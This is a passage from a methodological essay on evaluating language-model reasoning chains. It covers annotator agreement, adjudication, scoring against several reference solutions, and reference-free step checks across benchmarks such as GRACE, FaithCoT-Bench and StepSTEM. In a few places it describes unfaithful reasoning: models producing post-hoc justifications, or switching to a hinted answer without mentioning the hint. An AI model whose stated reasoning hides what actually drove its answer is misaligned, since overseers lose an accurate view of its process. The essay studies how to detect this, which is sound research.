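At first, Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step. They stopped partly because annotators tried to stay too close to the reference, even when the model's earlier steps belonged to a different, valid approach. In the pens problem, this would be like correcting "12 × 2.25 = 26" to "12 × 3 = 36". Uesato and colleagues list this among their less carefully checked observations, but it suggests that annotators can fall back on the reference when writing a step, even if the rule for judging steps allows other approaches.

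### What clear definitions achieve in GRACE

*GRACE*, released in June 2026, is a stronger example because its material is less clear-cut than arithmetic. Pham and colleagues collected 160,000 chains from ten models that answered questions from supplied documents. A step is faithful if the documents support every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. An unfaithful step falls into one of eight categories, such as contradicting the documents or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow.

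To find the categories, the researchers had a model criticise steps freely, sorted about 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters, and merged the clusters by hand into eight categories. They repeated the procedure with a different model and got the same eight. But the two models agreed less on which faults the steps had. When the researchers sorted both models' criticisms into the original categories, reversed reasoning made up 25.7% of one model's inference errors and 13.3% of the other's.

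Three judge models labelled all the chains and agreed unanimously on whether a step was faithful 79.2% of the time. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose 437 chains, with 2,044 steps in total, on which the judges disagreed. Four trained annotators worked in pairs, and both members of a pair labelled the same chains independently. Where they differed, a fifth person discussed the conflict with them and decided. Kappa was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for the category of error.

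These are good figures for chains on which the models had disagreed. A kappa of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of 91 or 92% at the rates of unfaithful steps in this test set. If the researchers calculated kappa before adjudication, the fifth person had to settle about 170 of the 2,044 steps.

One published example shows how a definition can prevent a dispute. A model must name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. Its first step is that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but appears nowhere in the documents. A reader asked whether the step is "right" might well accept it, but under the definition it is unfaithful.

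Judge models also agreed more closely with the human labels when given the definitions. Pham and colleagues scored them with F1, which rewards finding unfaithful steps and penalises false alarms. Without the list of categories, Gemma-4-31B fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B from 74.6 to 68.7. The chains and documents were the same in both conditions, so the change in instructions alone caused the drop.

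For context faithfulness, *GRACE* supports the case for one adjudicated reference rather well. But its annotators compared each step with the documents and never had to decide which steps a good chain should contain, so it does not show that people can settle that question.

### Agreement after discussion

*FaithCoT-Bench* (ICLR 2026) applies adjudication to process faithfulness, which annotators can't observe. In the first round, two experts independently labelled each chain and rated their confidence. If they thought a chain unfaithful, they also named the reason and the steps responsible. In the second round, they discussed every case of disagreement or low confidence and refined their list of reasons. In the third, they checked each other's labels against the refined list until they agreed, and discarded any chain they couldn't agree on. Shen and colleagues report a final kappa between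 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject.

The final kappa is weak evidence of how the experts would have labelled the chains separately. They may have corrected each other's slips, or the more persuasive one may have won. Shen and colleagues say that they prioritised persuasion and justification over majority voting, but a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two people. The kappa is also puzzling because it should be 1 if the experts kept only chains on which they reached consensus, and the paper does not explain what disagreement remained.

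Pham and colleagues do not say at which stage they calculated kappa for *GRACE*. Their annotators started out working independently, so 0.82 may measure independent agreement, but it is unsafe to assume so.

A better test of adjudicated labels would be to give the same chains to a second panel and see whether it reaches the same labels. Neither benchmark reports such a test. Without it, a high kappa after discussion could mean that the rule is clear, or only that these people learned to apply it the same way.

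### The effect of discarding disputed cases

Discarding disputed cases raises measured agreement even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example, two annotators disagreed on 15 of 100 steps, and kappa was 0.31. Suppose they discard ten of the disputed steps, five in each direction. They now agree on 85 of the remaining 90, and kappa rises to 0.64, which moves them from fair to above moderate on the conventional scale.

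The discarded steps also made up half of all the steps that at least one annotator had called unfaithful. A test on the remaining steps will include fewer borderline cases than actual use would.

The size of this effect in *FaithCoT-Bench* is unknown, because Shen and colleagues don't say how many chains they discarded. Their 378 questions and four models could have produced 1,512 chains, and 1,183 appear in the published breakdown. The missing 329 is only an upper bound, since it presumably includes chains that were unusable for other reasons.

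*GRACE* did most of its selection before anyone labelled a step. Two of its four sources, ReClor and LogiQA, contain logic questions from competitive exams. Many of these ask which new fact would weaken an argument, or which unstated assumption it needs. The correct answer to such a question isn't in the passage, so Pham and colleagues considered context faithfulness ill-defined for these questions. They used a model to filter them out, which removed 65% of ReClor. The filter and a minimum passage length together removed 52% of LogiQA. Annotators then screened out chains they judged unsuitable.

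Removing the questions for which the researchers' definition gave no clear verdict is a reasonable way to limit a benchmark's scope. But it would be circular to cite the resulting agreement as evidence that most disagreement comes from vagueness and slips, because one would expect slips and small ambiguities in the questions that were kept. For ReClor, about a third of the original questions remained.

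The filter's instructions exclude questions that ask for the flaw in an argument, but at least one such question got through. A published test example asks on what grounds an argument is "most vulnerable to criticism". According to the argument, a man committed fraud by selling a defective bicycle as sound, although he knew very little about its condition. The model's first step is that this fits the definition of fraud, and its second is that fraud requires knowledge of the defect. The annotators labelled the first step unfaithful, but it could also be read as stating the argument before criticising it, which is a natural way to begin answering such a question.

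### Which steps the experts expected

Adjudication can also turn the annotators' shared expectation into a label. Step skipping is the most common sign of unfaithfulness in *FaithCoT-Bench*, and identifying it depends on which steps the annotator considers essential. If both experts consider the same steps essential, they will agree on the label, and discussion will not reveal the assumption they share.

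The second most common sign, at 19.74%, has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues call it selective explanation bias, which means that the chain contains a long argument for the chosen option and little about the others. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and comparing the options is a sensible method for some of them. But a model that calculates that 12 pens cost 27 pounds can pick the option marked 27 without discussing 28.80. Omitting the other options would then be faithful, because the calculation never used them. It is unclear whether the experts would have faulted such a chain, but they could have done so under the definition.

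These two signs account for 44% of the total. Both may sometimes indicate that a model reached its answer first and produced a justification afterwards. But they also occur when a model takes a shorter route than the annotators would, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone which happened.

### Do the labels follow the answer?

The experts' labels may also depend on whether the answer was right. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed the public release of the dataset and found that 233 of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, or 69%, had wrong answers. In that release, the experts labelled as unfaithful 45% of the chains with wrong answers and 14% of those with correct answers.

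The size of the gap depends on the version of the data. In the counts that Shen and colleagues published, 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) had wrong answers. They calculated a correlation of 0.286 between correctness and faithfulness and called it weak. The same calculation on the later release gives about 0.35. The number of labelled chains grew from 1,183 to 1,303 between the two versions, but the number with a correct answer and an unfaithful label fell from 185 to 107, so at least 78 chains in that group must have changed label or left the dataset. Angdembay and colleagues could not recover the earlier labels to find out which, but the experts' reference does not appear to have been final.

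The gap could reflect a real difference between chains that end in right answers and chains that end in wrong ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that models invent plausible explanations when they lack the relevant knowledge, and such chains would tend to end in wrong answers. Alternatively, an annotator who knows that the answer is wrong may look harder for a fault. In one published example, the model chooses the wrong option for the main point of a passage about ancestor worship. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because of an "unexplained leap" to that option. The chain does justify the choice, though poorly, by saying that the option fits the passage's emphasis on cultural significance. The experts might not have objected to an equally thin justification for the right option.

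The experts were told that correctness was not the issue, and they did not simply grade answers. But correctness may still have influenced their judgments in the less obvious cases.

Angdembay and colleagues raise this worry and consider it plausible that the experts could see whether the answer was right. They reply that their main results hold when they use the dataset's separate yes-or-no label instead of its four-way code, which combines faithfulness with correctness. They also found some of the same results in chains that no annotator had labelled. To collect these chains, they took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

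Neither reply rules out the possibility that knowing the correct answer influenced the experts' labels. The yes-or-no label matches the four-way code on 95.7% of chains, and if knowledge of the answer affected one, it probably affected the other. The hint experiment supports the paper's conclusions about detection methods, but it can't show how the experts made their decisions. Angdembay and colleagues therefore limit their claim about where unfaithfulness occurs to this benchmark's annotations. Hiding the correct answer from half the annotators would test its influence more directly.

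The answer matters because researchers use such labels to judge detectors. Angdembay and colleagues measured how often a signal ranks a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, where guessing would give 0.5. Using only whether the chain's final answer was wrong gave 0.696. None of the automatic metrics they tested did better, but a judge model scored 0.782 on the full set of labelled chains. Among chains with wrong answers, where correctness can't help separate faithful from unfaithful, the judge scored 0.679 and the metrics were indistinguishable from guessing.

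One metric was even inverted. It removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the model's answer changes, on the theory that the answer depends on the steps in a faithful chain. It scored 0.349 against the experts' labels, so answers tended to depend less on the steps in chains the experts considered faithful. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can really solve a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. The metric was also inverted on the hint chains, at 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for another, so the experts' labels are probably not the whole cause. But a researcher with only the settled labels could not have told whether the metric or the labels were at fault.

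### Clear cases and single labels

Defenders of adjudication can answer much of this by pointing to how labels are used. A benchmark needs cases with known answers. If careful people can't agree whether a step is faithful, a model's verdict on it can't be scored as right or wrong, so including the step only adds noise. Defenders can also argue that training needs a definite target, because the developer must either reward a step or not.

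The first point is valid but limited. A detector that fails on clear cases is of little use, so it makes sense to test it on those before trying harder ones. But success on clear cases doesn't show that the detector works on all cases.

Some evidence supports the second. Pham and colleagues trained a reward model on single step labels and used it to train small models to answer questions. For the smallest model, rewarding answers alone raised its score on the logic questions from 50.7 to 53.5 but lowered the average faithfulness of its steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding the reward for faithful steps raised the score to 56.0 and faithfulness to 74.6%. The gains were smaller for larger models, and one of the models that measured faithfulness had also helped produce the training labels, but the answers improved too.

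Those labels came from agreement among the judge models, with no human adjudication. In the older experiments on word problems, even labels for individual steps mattered less than one might expect. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on human step labels and another only on whether the answer was right, then used each to choose among a model's solutions. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a flawed step with the first reward model and 4.4% with the second, a difference well within the range of disagreement between annotators. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

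Training may need one label per step, but that label can be useful even if others are defensible. A developer can adopt a convention, such as labeling steps that use outside knowledge as unfaithful, and train a model to follow it. But when an evaluator reports that 20% of a model's steps are unfaithful, readers need to know how much of that figure depends on the convention.

Researchers can accept the reply without discarding the disputed cases. REVEAL's creators moved the 18% of answers with undecided steps into a separate set, which kept the benchmark clear and let others study what the annotators had disagreed about. At a minimum, benchmark creators can report how many cases they discarded and publish the labels annotators gave before the discussion.

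## The case for scoring against several references

Adjudication can settle which label a step deserves, but it doesn't help when a valid chain loses marks for taking a different route from the reference. Some researchers compare each chain with several references and keep its score against the closest one. Others convert every decomposition to a common form before comparing. The first method assumes that valid routes are few enough to list, and the second assumes that they are similar enough for a program to recognise as the same.

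### One tree for each question

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) encountered the problem early, in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 explanations of answers to grade-school science questions. Each explanation is a tree that combines known facts into intermediate conclusions and ends with the answer. Annotators wrote one tree per question, and the researchers scored a model's tree automatically by comparing it with the annotators' tree, which they treated as the only valid one apart from reorderings.

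They used F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's items that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's items that the model has):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dalvi and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the facts, the steps and the intermediate conclusions. A step matches only if it combines exactly the same inputs as a step in the reference. Suppose the annotators' tree goes from three facts to the answer in one step, while a model first combines facts 1 and 2 into a conclusion, then combines that conclusion with fact 3 to reach the answer. The model's tree is valid, but it scores 100% on facts and 0% on steps. The two trees differ only in their level of detail, as Routes A and C do. In another example, about why a chocolate bar changes shape when it melts, both trees use identical facts but organise them differently,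 and the model's valid tree again scores 0% on steps.

The researchers had expected such cases to be rare in the easiest version of the task, where the model receives only the facts in the annotators' tree. When they rated 50 trees from this version by hand, they accepted 58%. The automatic comparison put the share of fully correct trees at 35.6%. The sample is small, but a 95% interval around 58% runs from about 44% to 72%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In the hardest version, where the model has to search a large collection of facts, the researchers removed sentences similar to those in the annotators' tree so that a model could not use them to build another valid tree. Removing alternatives makes the automatic score more accurate, but it does little to help an evaluator who wants to give credit for them.

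An error of this kind lowers some systems' scores more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a system that always combines two statements at a time. For 26% of the test questions, the annotators' tree contains a step with more than two inputs, so the system could not match it however good its explanation was. On a sample of 100 questions, the automatic score was 36% for this system and 35% for each of two other systems. When people judged the same trees, they accepted 53% from the new system and 46% and 47% from the others, a lead of six or seven points instead of one.

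### Converting decompositions to a common form

One remedy is to remove harmless differences before making comparisons. Researchers developed it for question decompositions, which are plans for answering a question and don't contain the answers. In *BREAK It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) paid workers to write such plans for 83,978 questions. Experts checked 500 of the plans and found 97.4% correct, but a question can have more than one correct plan. For a request to list flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday, one plan in the paper has five steps, starting with all flights and then narrowing them by origin, destination, day and airline in turn. Another starts with "flights from Atlanta to Baltimore" and needs only two more steps, with the airline before the day.

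Wolfson and colleagues measured such differences with an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one plan's graph of steps into the other's. This measure penalizes small differences only slightly, but it should not penalize equivalent plans at all.

Hasson and Berant (2021), in *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, went further. Their method first translates each step into a logical form, which names an operation and what it applies to. "Return #1 from Toronto" becomes a filter applied to the result of step 1, with "from Toronto" as the condition. The program then makes three kinds of change:

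- It removes uninformative words such as prepositions, and replaces synonyms with a single word.
- It merges steps that people often write either together or apart, such as a series of filters or a filter that follows the initial selection.
- It puts the remaining steps in a standard order. Steps that use no earlier result come first, then steps that depend only on those, and so on, with alphabetical order within each layer.

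Two plans match if the results are identical. Under these rules, both flight plans reduce to a single step that selects flights using the same conditions, so they match.

An older metric that standardised only the wording marked 40% of 50 model-written plans as correct, and the new one marked 52%. Neither accepted a plan that the researchers considered wrong. That is reassuring, because merging could easily go too far. For example, if a program drops "from" and "to" and sorts the remaining words, a flight from Atlanta to Baltimore looks the same as one from Baltimore to Atlanta.

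The method still missed many valid plans. Hasson and Berant examined 30 supposed errors from each of three models and found that 70%, 40% and 73% were correct. For example, one question asks how many yards longer the longest field goal was than the second longest. The reference plan looks up the longest and the second longest. A model instead found the longest, removed it from the list and took the longest of the rest. Both plans are valid, but merging and reordering steps will not turn one into the other.

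As with the trees, the missed plans distort comparisons between models. The three models scored 47%, 44% and 47% on the development questions. If the samples of 30 are representative, the true figures would be about 84%, 66% and 86%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the second model, which seemed to be three points behind the others, was really closer to twenty points behind.

Better rules can solve only part of this, as the pens problem shows. A rule that merges "a quarter of 36 is 9" with "36 − 9 = 27" turns Route C into Route A. To unite A with B, the program would also need a rule that the discount can be applied before or after multiplying by 12. It could then reduce all three routes to 3 × 12 × 0.75, but that expression omits 36, 9 and 2.25, leaving no intermediate results to compare. Normalisation works well for differences in wording, order and detail, but when two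 routes really differ, a program can make them identical only by discarding the steps the evaluator wanted to examine.

### Keeping the best score

The other remedy is to keep the routes separate and list them. The best-of-references score is the highest score a chain obtains against any one of several references:

best score = max over references k of score(chain, reference k)

In the pens example, F1 covers the intermediate results but not the final answer of 27, since every route shares it. The intermediate results are 36 for Route A, 2.25 for Route B, and 36 and 9 for Route C. If Route A is the only reference, a chain that follows Route B scores 0. A chain that follows Route C has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3. The table shows the scores when the evaluator adds Route B as a second reference.

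| Chain | Intermediate results | F1 against A | F1 against B | Best of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 36 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Route C | 36, 9 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Route A, then a check by Route B | 36, 2.25 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The score for the chain that follows Route B rises from 0 to 1, as it should. The chain that follows Route C still scores 2/3 unless the evaluator adds Route C to the list of references or merges its last two steps, so the two remedies work best together.

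StepSTEM, an April 2026 benchmark described in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, applies this approach to much harder material. Its 283 problems are mostly graduate-level science and engineering questions that combine text with a picture. Of these, 72 have a second reference solution and 14 have a third. Experts looked for alternative solutions themselves and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for more. They kept a solution only after verifying that it was correct and substantially different from the others.

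The scoring begins by aligning the chain's written steps with those of a reference. A small language model supplies a similarity for every pair of steps, and a program then looks for the best set of pairs that keeps both sequences in order. Suppose the reference is Route C, the chain follows Route A, and the similarities are these invented ones:

| Reference step | Chain: "12 × 3 = 36" | Chain: "36 less a quarter is 27" |
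|---|---|---|
| "12 × 3 = 36" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "A quarter of 36 is 9" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "36 − 9 = 27" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The usual technique for this is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. Let best(i, j) be the highest total similarity using only the first i reference steps and the first j chain steps. The program can skip a reference step, skip a chain step or pair the two:

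best(i, j) = max{ best(i − 1, j), best(i, j − 1), best(i − 1, j − 1) + similarity(i, j) }

The alignment works down the table, pairing the two statements that the price is 36, skipping the 9, and pairing the two statements that end in 27. The total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and the alignment score is the average over the matched pairs, 0.85. Skips are allowed so that extra detail, like that in Route C, doesn't lower the chain's score. But omitting an important step wouldn't lower the average either.

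StepSTEM therefore adds a judge model, partly to address the objection that alignment penalises a valid chain for doing things in a different order. The judge reads the whole chain and decides whether it covers each key point of the reference, whatever the order or level of detail. The final score weights alignment and coverage equally, taking the square root of the average of their squares, and each chain keeps its highest score across the references. The drawings in a chain go through a similar process.

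One problem is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. The first reference solution calculates each mass's contribution from its position and velocity and adds them up. The second uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the masses are distributed, and multiplies it by the angular velocity. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, came closest to the first solution and scored 0.6453. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the second and scored 0.7009, and both reached the right answer. Qwen3.5-122B partly followed the second solution but dropped part of one component of the answer, and scored 0.3635.

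The method works here as its defenders hope, since neither correct chain has to match the other and the flawed one scores much lower. But both correct chains still lost about a third of the marks against their nearest references, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that 35% of the reasoning was wrong or missing.

Adding more references also can't correct for a convention that they all share. On average, a StepSTEM reference has 4.0 written steps and 3.3 drawn ones, and a model that cannot draw gets zero for the drawings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most correct written answers, 38.29% each, but their average process scores were only about 38 out of 100. GPT-5.4 with its image generator answered 33.21% correctly and scored 71.52. Gemini's 0.7009 in the angular-momentum case presumably leaves the drawings out. StepSTEM penalizes missing drawings deliberately, because it is meant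 to test reasoning with pictures, but someone who solved a problem entirely in words would lose marks against every reference.

### Grading unfinished proofs

Several references are especially useful when a chain is incomplete. If a chain for the pens problem stops after the step showing that each pen costs 2.25 pounds, an evaluator who knows Route B can see that only one multiplication is left, while an evaluator who has only Route A might think the chain contains no progress at all.

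*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to proofs from mathematics olympiads. It argues that a model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to judge partial progress by another. Its system collects correct solutions from an online forum and groups similar ones. To grade a new proof, the system uses the most similar group as the reference, breaks that reference into its main ideas, and divides seven points among them in a marking scheme.

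The researchers compared the system's grades with human grades on two sets of model-written proofs. The first has 90 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The second comes from MathArena, a site where human judges had graded models' attempts at two 2025 olympiads. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade both sets. The table gives the average error on the seven-point scale.

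| Grading method | Shortlist | MathArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Nearest reference, no marking scheme | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Nearest reference and basic marking scheme | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Nearest reference and best marking scheme | 1.19 | 1.26 |

The best marking schemes cut the error by about a third on one set and by nearly half on the other. Averaging repeated grades from the simple method did not consistently help, so the gain does not come merely from more computation.

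However, most of the gain comes from the marking scheme. On MathArena, the reference alone reduced the error by only 0.05 points, although it improved some of the other measures more. None of the variants replaced the nearest correct solution with an arbitrary one, so the results don't show how much the grader benefits from having several to choose from. They support giving a grader a worked solution and a marking scheme, but they are only weak evidence that adding more references helps.

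Mahdavi and colleagues also have the grader treat any contradiction between the proof and the reference as an error in the proof. This is reasonable if the two follow the same route. If the match is poor, the proof might define a quantity differently and appear to contradict the reference when it does not.

### A match does not reveal the computation

Adding Route B to the list is an improvement, because a model that uses Route B no longer loses marks for writing it. But that model would also score 1 if it wrote Route A, and so would a model that copied 27 from a hint and made up either route afterwards.

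EntailmentBank makes the distinction unusually clear because the model receives the correct answer along with the question. Its tree, however good, cannot be a record of how it found the answer. The set-up is sensible for testing whether a model can produce a valid derivation, which was Dalvi and colleagues' aim. A close match with a reference is good evidence of plausibility and some evidence of validity, but no evidence of process faithfulness.

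Defenders of several references could accept this and use the method only to judge whether a solution is sound and complete. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* offers some evidence that it works for that purpose, since chains with correct answers score higher than chains with wrong ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge found 87% of the written key points in chains with correct answers and 62% in chains with wrong answers.

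Part of this difference may come from the judge's instructions, though. The judge is told to treat a clearly correct final derivation as evidence that the chain covers unstated intermediate points, provided that these are standard consequences, and to give credit when in doubt. The difference was much smaller, 71 against 64, in the alignment score for written steps, which does not depend on the judge. So the scores probably do reflect something about the quality of the solution, but less than the judge's figures suggest.

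### Chains that use two routes

The last row of the pens table is a chain that finds the answer by Route A and then checks it by Route B. Every step is correct, and the check makes the answer more trustworthy. Yet the chain scores only 2/3, less than it would have without the check, because the 2.25 counts as unnecessary when the reference is Route A, and the 36 does when it is Route B.

Evaluators could avoid this result by using recall alone, which does not penalise extra steps. But a chain could then gain marks by including steps from every approach. A chain that solves the first half of a long problem by one route and the second half by another would also still lose marks, because it would contain only half of each reference.

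Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. A problem with five stages and two valid methods for each has 2⁵ = 32 complete routes. A defender could reply that the evaluator should list the ten methods and match each stage separately. This would work well where all the methods for a stage end in the same intermediate result, so that the next stage can start from it. Routes A and B share no intermediate result before 27.

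Mixed chains also complicate StepSTEM's proposal to measure the gap between a chain's best and worst scores on problems with several references. StepSTEM reports that the same chain could score very differently depending on the reference, and interprets a larger gap as a sign that the valid solutions are more diverse. If that is right, the gap would show where a single reference is most likely to be unfair.

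The pens example supports this for a chain that follows one route. With A and B as references, a chain on Route B has a gap of 1. With A and C, which are more alike, a chain on Route A has a gap of only 1/3. But a chain that uses both A and B scores 2/3 against each, so its gap is 0, even though the references differ as much as before. A chain that matches neither also has a gap of 0. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the listed routes differ, but a small one may only mean that the chain matches them equally well or equally badly. Comparing the references directly would measure their diversity without this problem.

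### Incomplete lists

The gap also doesn't account for routes that nobody has listed. In StepSTEM, 211 of the 283 problems have a single reference. The experts found a second solution for 34 of the 111 engineering problems and 30 of the 94 physics problems, but for only one of the 30 mathematics problems. Mathematicians often prove the same result in several ways, so it would be surprising if the other 29 really had only one solution. The selection may have favoured problems with a single natural method, or the experts may have found it harder to think of alternatives.

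A valid chain whose route is missing from the list gets a low score, just as it would with a single reference. StepSTEM's human check could not have revealed many such cases, because its three experts used the same list of references as the automatic scoring. They scored chains from four models on 20 problems by counting how many steps of a reference each chain had covered, in order and from the beginning. Their scores broadly followed the automatic ones, but both methods would have given a low score to a valid chain if the list omitted its route.

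Adding references can inflate a chain's maximum score, which can rise but never fall as the list grows. Some of the increase is justified, as when Route B goes from 0 to 1, but some is luck, because similarity scores are noisy and each added reference gives the chain another chance of a high one. Suppose a chain follows none of the references, and its scores against them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The same chain's expected maximum score is 0.40 with one reference, about 0.46 with two and about 0.48 with three.

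Comparisons between subjects therefore need care. StepSTEM's 111 engineering problems have 48 additional references among them, while its 30 mathematics problems have one. Even if a model reasoned equally well in both subjects, it would have more chances of a good match in engineering. Comparisons between models are safer because all of them are scored against the same list, but the list may still favor some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested some of the alternative solutions and were then among the models tested. If each tends to suggest the strategies it would use itself, the list will suit these two better than it suits the other models. A benchmark can limit these biases by keeping its list fixed between comparisons and reporting scores separately for problems with one, two and three references.

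Taking the maximum also treats a route that almost everyone takes the same as one that only a single expert thought of. This seems a strength when judging whether a solution is sound, because being unusual doesn't make a proof less valid, though some researchers would rather weight routes by popularity.

Defenders can fairly say that an incomplete list is still better than a single reference and can improve over time. When a chain reaches the correct answer but gets a low score, an expert can read it and add its route to the list if it is valid. This would probably work well for school arithmetic, where new routes should soon become rare. It is less promising for research-level problems, where each strong new model may find another approach. Dalvi and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they tried their system on a second dataset. They scored each tree against the closest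 of several listed ones, and 26% matched completely, but they warned that the list did not include every valid explanation and that the scoring might have missed good answers.

The expert who reads the low-scoring chain also has to decide whether its steps are right without a matching reference. The list of references can grow only if someone can make that judgement reliably, and if a judge model could make it too, evaluators would need the list less.

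## The case for judging each step without a reference

Some researchers would have evaluators judge each chain on its own, without a list of references. The evaluators would mark a step down only if it is false or does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so the number of valid routes through a problem would not matter.

All three routes through the pens problem pass, because every calculation in them is correct and follows from the question or an earlier step. A chain that follows Route A and then checks the total by Route B also passes, although it scored only 2/3 against its closest reference. But a chain that takes off the 25% by dividing 36 by 1.25 fails at that step, whichever route the evaluator prefers.

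Mathematicians already grade proofs in much this way. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. They told the experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Each problem also came with a rubric that a model had drafted and experts had revised, and the graders might not have done as well without any materials.

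Judge models graded the same proofs more leniently than human graders did. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the human graders passed 67.7%. This is a problem for reference-free scoring because evaluators will have to use models to judge large numbers of chains.

### Validity and redundancy scores

An early attempt to automate the approach was ReasonEval, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built from models that are now long out of date. ReasonEval is a language model trained on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. It estimates the probability that a step is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong). Two scores follow:

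validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

A chain's validity is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. Suppose a chain follows Route A and then checks the answer by Route B, with these invented probabilities:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 3 = 36" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
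| "36 less a quarter is 27" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| "Check: 12 × 2.25 = 27" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The chain's validity is 0.95 and its redundancy is 0.65. Xia and colleagues mostly used cut-offs of 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy, so this chain would count as valid but redundant.

Xia and colleagues tested the validity score on 159 solutions that reached the correct final answer, though 83 contained a wrong step. The best version gave a random sound step a higher score than a random wrong one 92.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate set of solutions, the best figure for redundant steps was only 72.2%. They say this figure is lower because redundancy is ambiguous.

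### Tracing support through a chain

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a method for evaluating reasoning on questions with no agreed answer, such as what a doctor should do next. The method uses a judge model only to assess how the steps relate to one another, not whether each step is right, and a fixed algorithm then completes the evaluation.

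The method splits the chain into segments at punctuation marks and treats the question as the first segment. For each later segment, a language model classifies sets of earlier segments by whether each set entails it, implies it more weakly, contradicts it or does none of these. Working backwards, the algorithm counts a segment as supported only if at least one set of earlier segments supports it and every member of that set is also supported, all the way back to the question.

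In Route C, "36 − 9 = 27" depends on the 36 and the 9. The 36 comes from the price and quantity in the question, and the 9 comes from the 36 and the discount in the question. Both numbers trace back to the question, so the step is supported. If the chain had instead introduced the 9 as a "member's discount" that isn't in the question, that step would be an orphan, meaning that nothing earlier supports it. The subtraction would then be unsupported too, because it depends on an orphan.

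Kohli and colleagues tested this on 40 real cases in paediatric urology. A small model recommended a next step for each patient and explained why, and two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning. Kohli and colleagues counted a segment as trustworthy only if it was clearly correct, and grouped hedged and partly true segments with the incorrect ones. They then had four open models judge the segments directly, and compared the results with those of the support search when the same models supplied the relations. Their main measure combines *p*, the share of trustworthy segments that a method passes, with *c*, the share of problem segments that it catches:

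balanced F1 = 2*pc* / (*p* + *c*)

The table adds the plain average of *p* and *c*, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Balanced F1, direct | Balanced F1, search | Average, direct | Average, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.340 | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.187 | 0.574 | 0.539 | 0.575 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.370 | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.563 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.079 | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.552 |

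The search made the models reject far more segments without making them much better at choosing which to reject. Balanced F1 rose sharply because it severely penalises one-sided judges, and the direct judges had passed almost everything; Qwen3-30B caught only 4.1% of the problem segments. The plain average barely changed for the largest model and fell for Gemma 4. Tossing a coin for each segment would score 0.5 on either measure. Rejecting more segments may still help someone screening medical advice, since a judge that approves everything is no use. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, had a balanced F1 of 0.560 and a plain average of 0.654, higher than any in the table.

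On 100 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, balanced F1 rose from 0.531 to 0.676 for Gemma 4 and from 0.465 to 0.600 for Qwen3-30B, but fell slightly for both GPT-OSS models.

The clinical results were modest partly because the physicians and the algorithm judged different things. The physicians judged whether a segment was clinically right, while the algorithm checked whether the earlier text supported it. Between 38% and 46% of the clinical segments were orphans, depending on the model. In one published example, the orphans include a claim that discomfort from the patient's enlarged veins tends to resolve by itself, which a doctor might know without deriving it from the patient's notes. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that an orphan need not be false, and that a well-supported step can rest on a false premise. An evaluator who wants to catch both false steps and steps that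 do not follow therefore needs two tests. Testing whether a step follows requires deciding how much background knowledge it can assume, which also divided REVEAL's annotators.

### References that mislead judges

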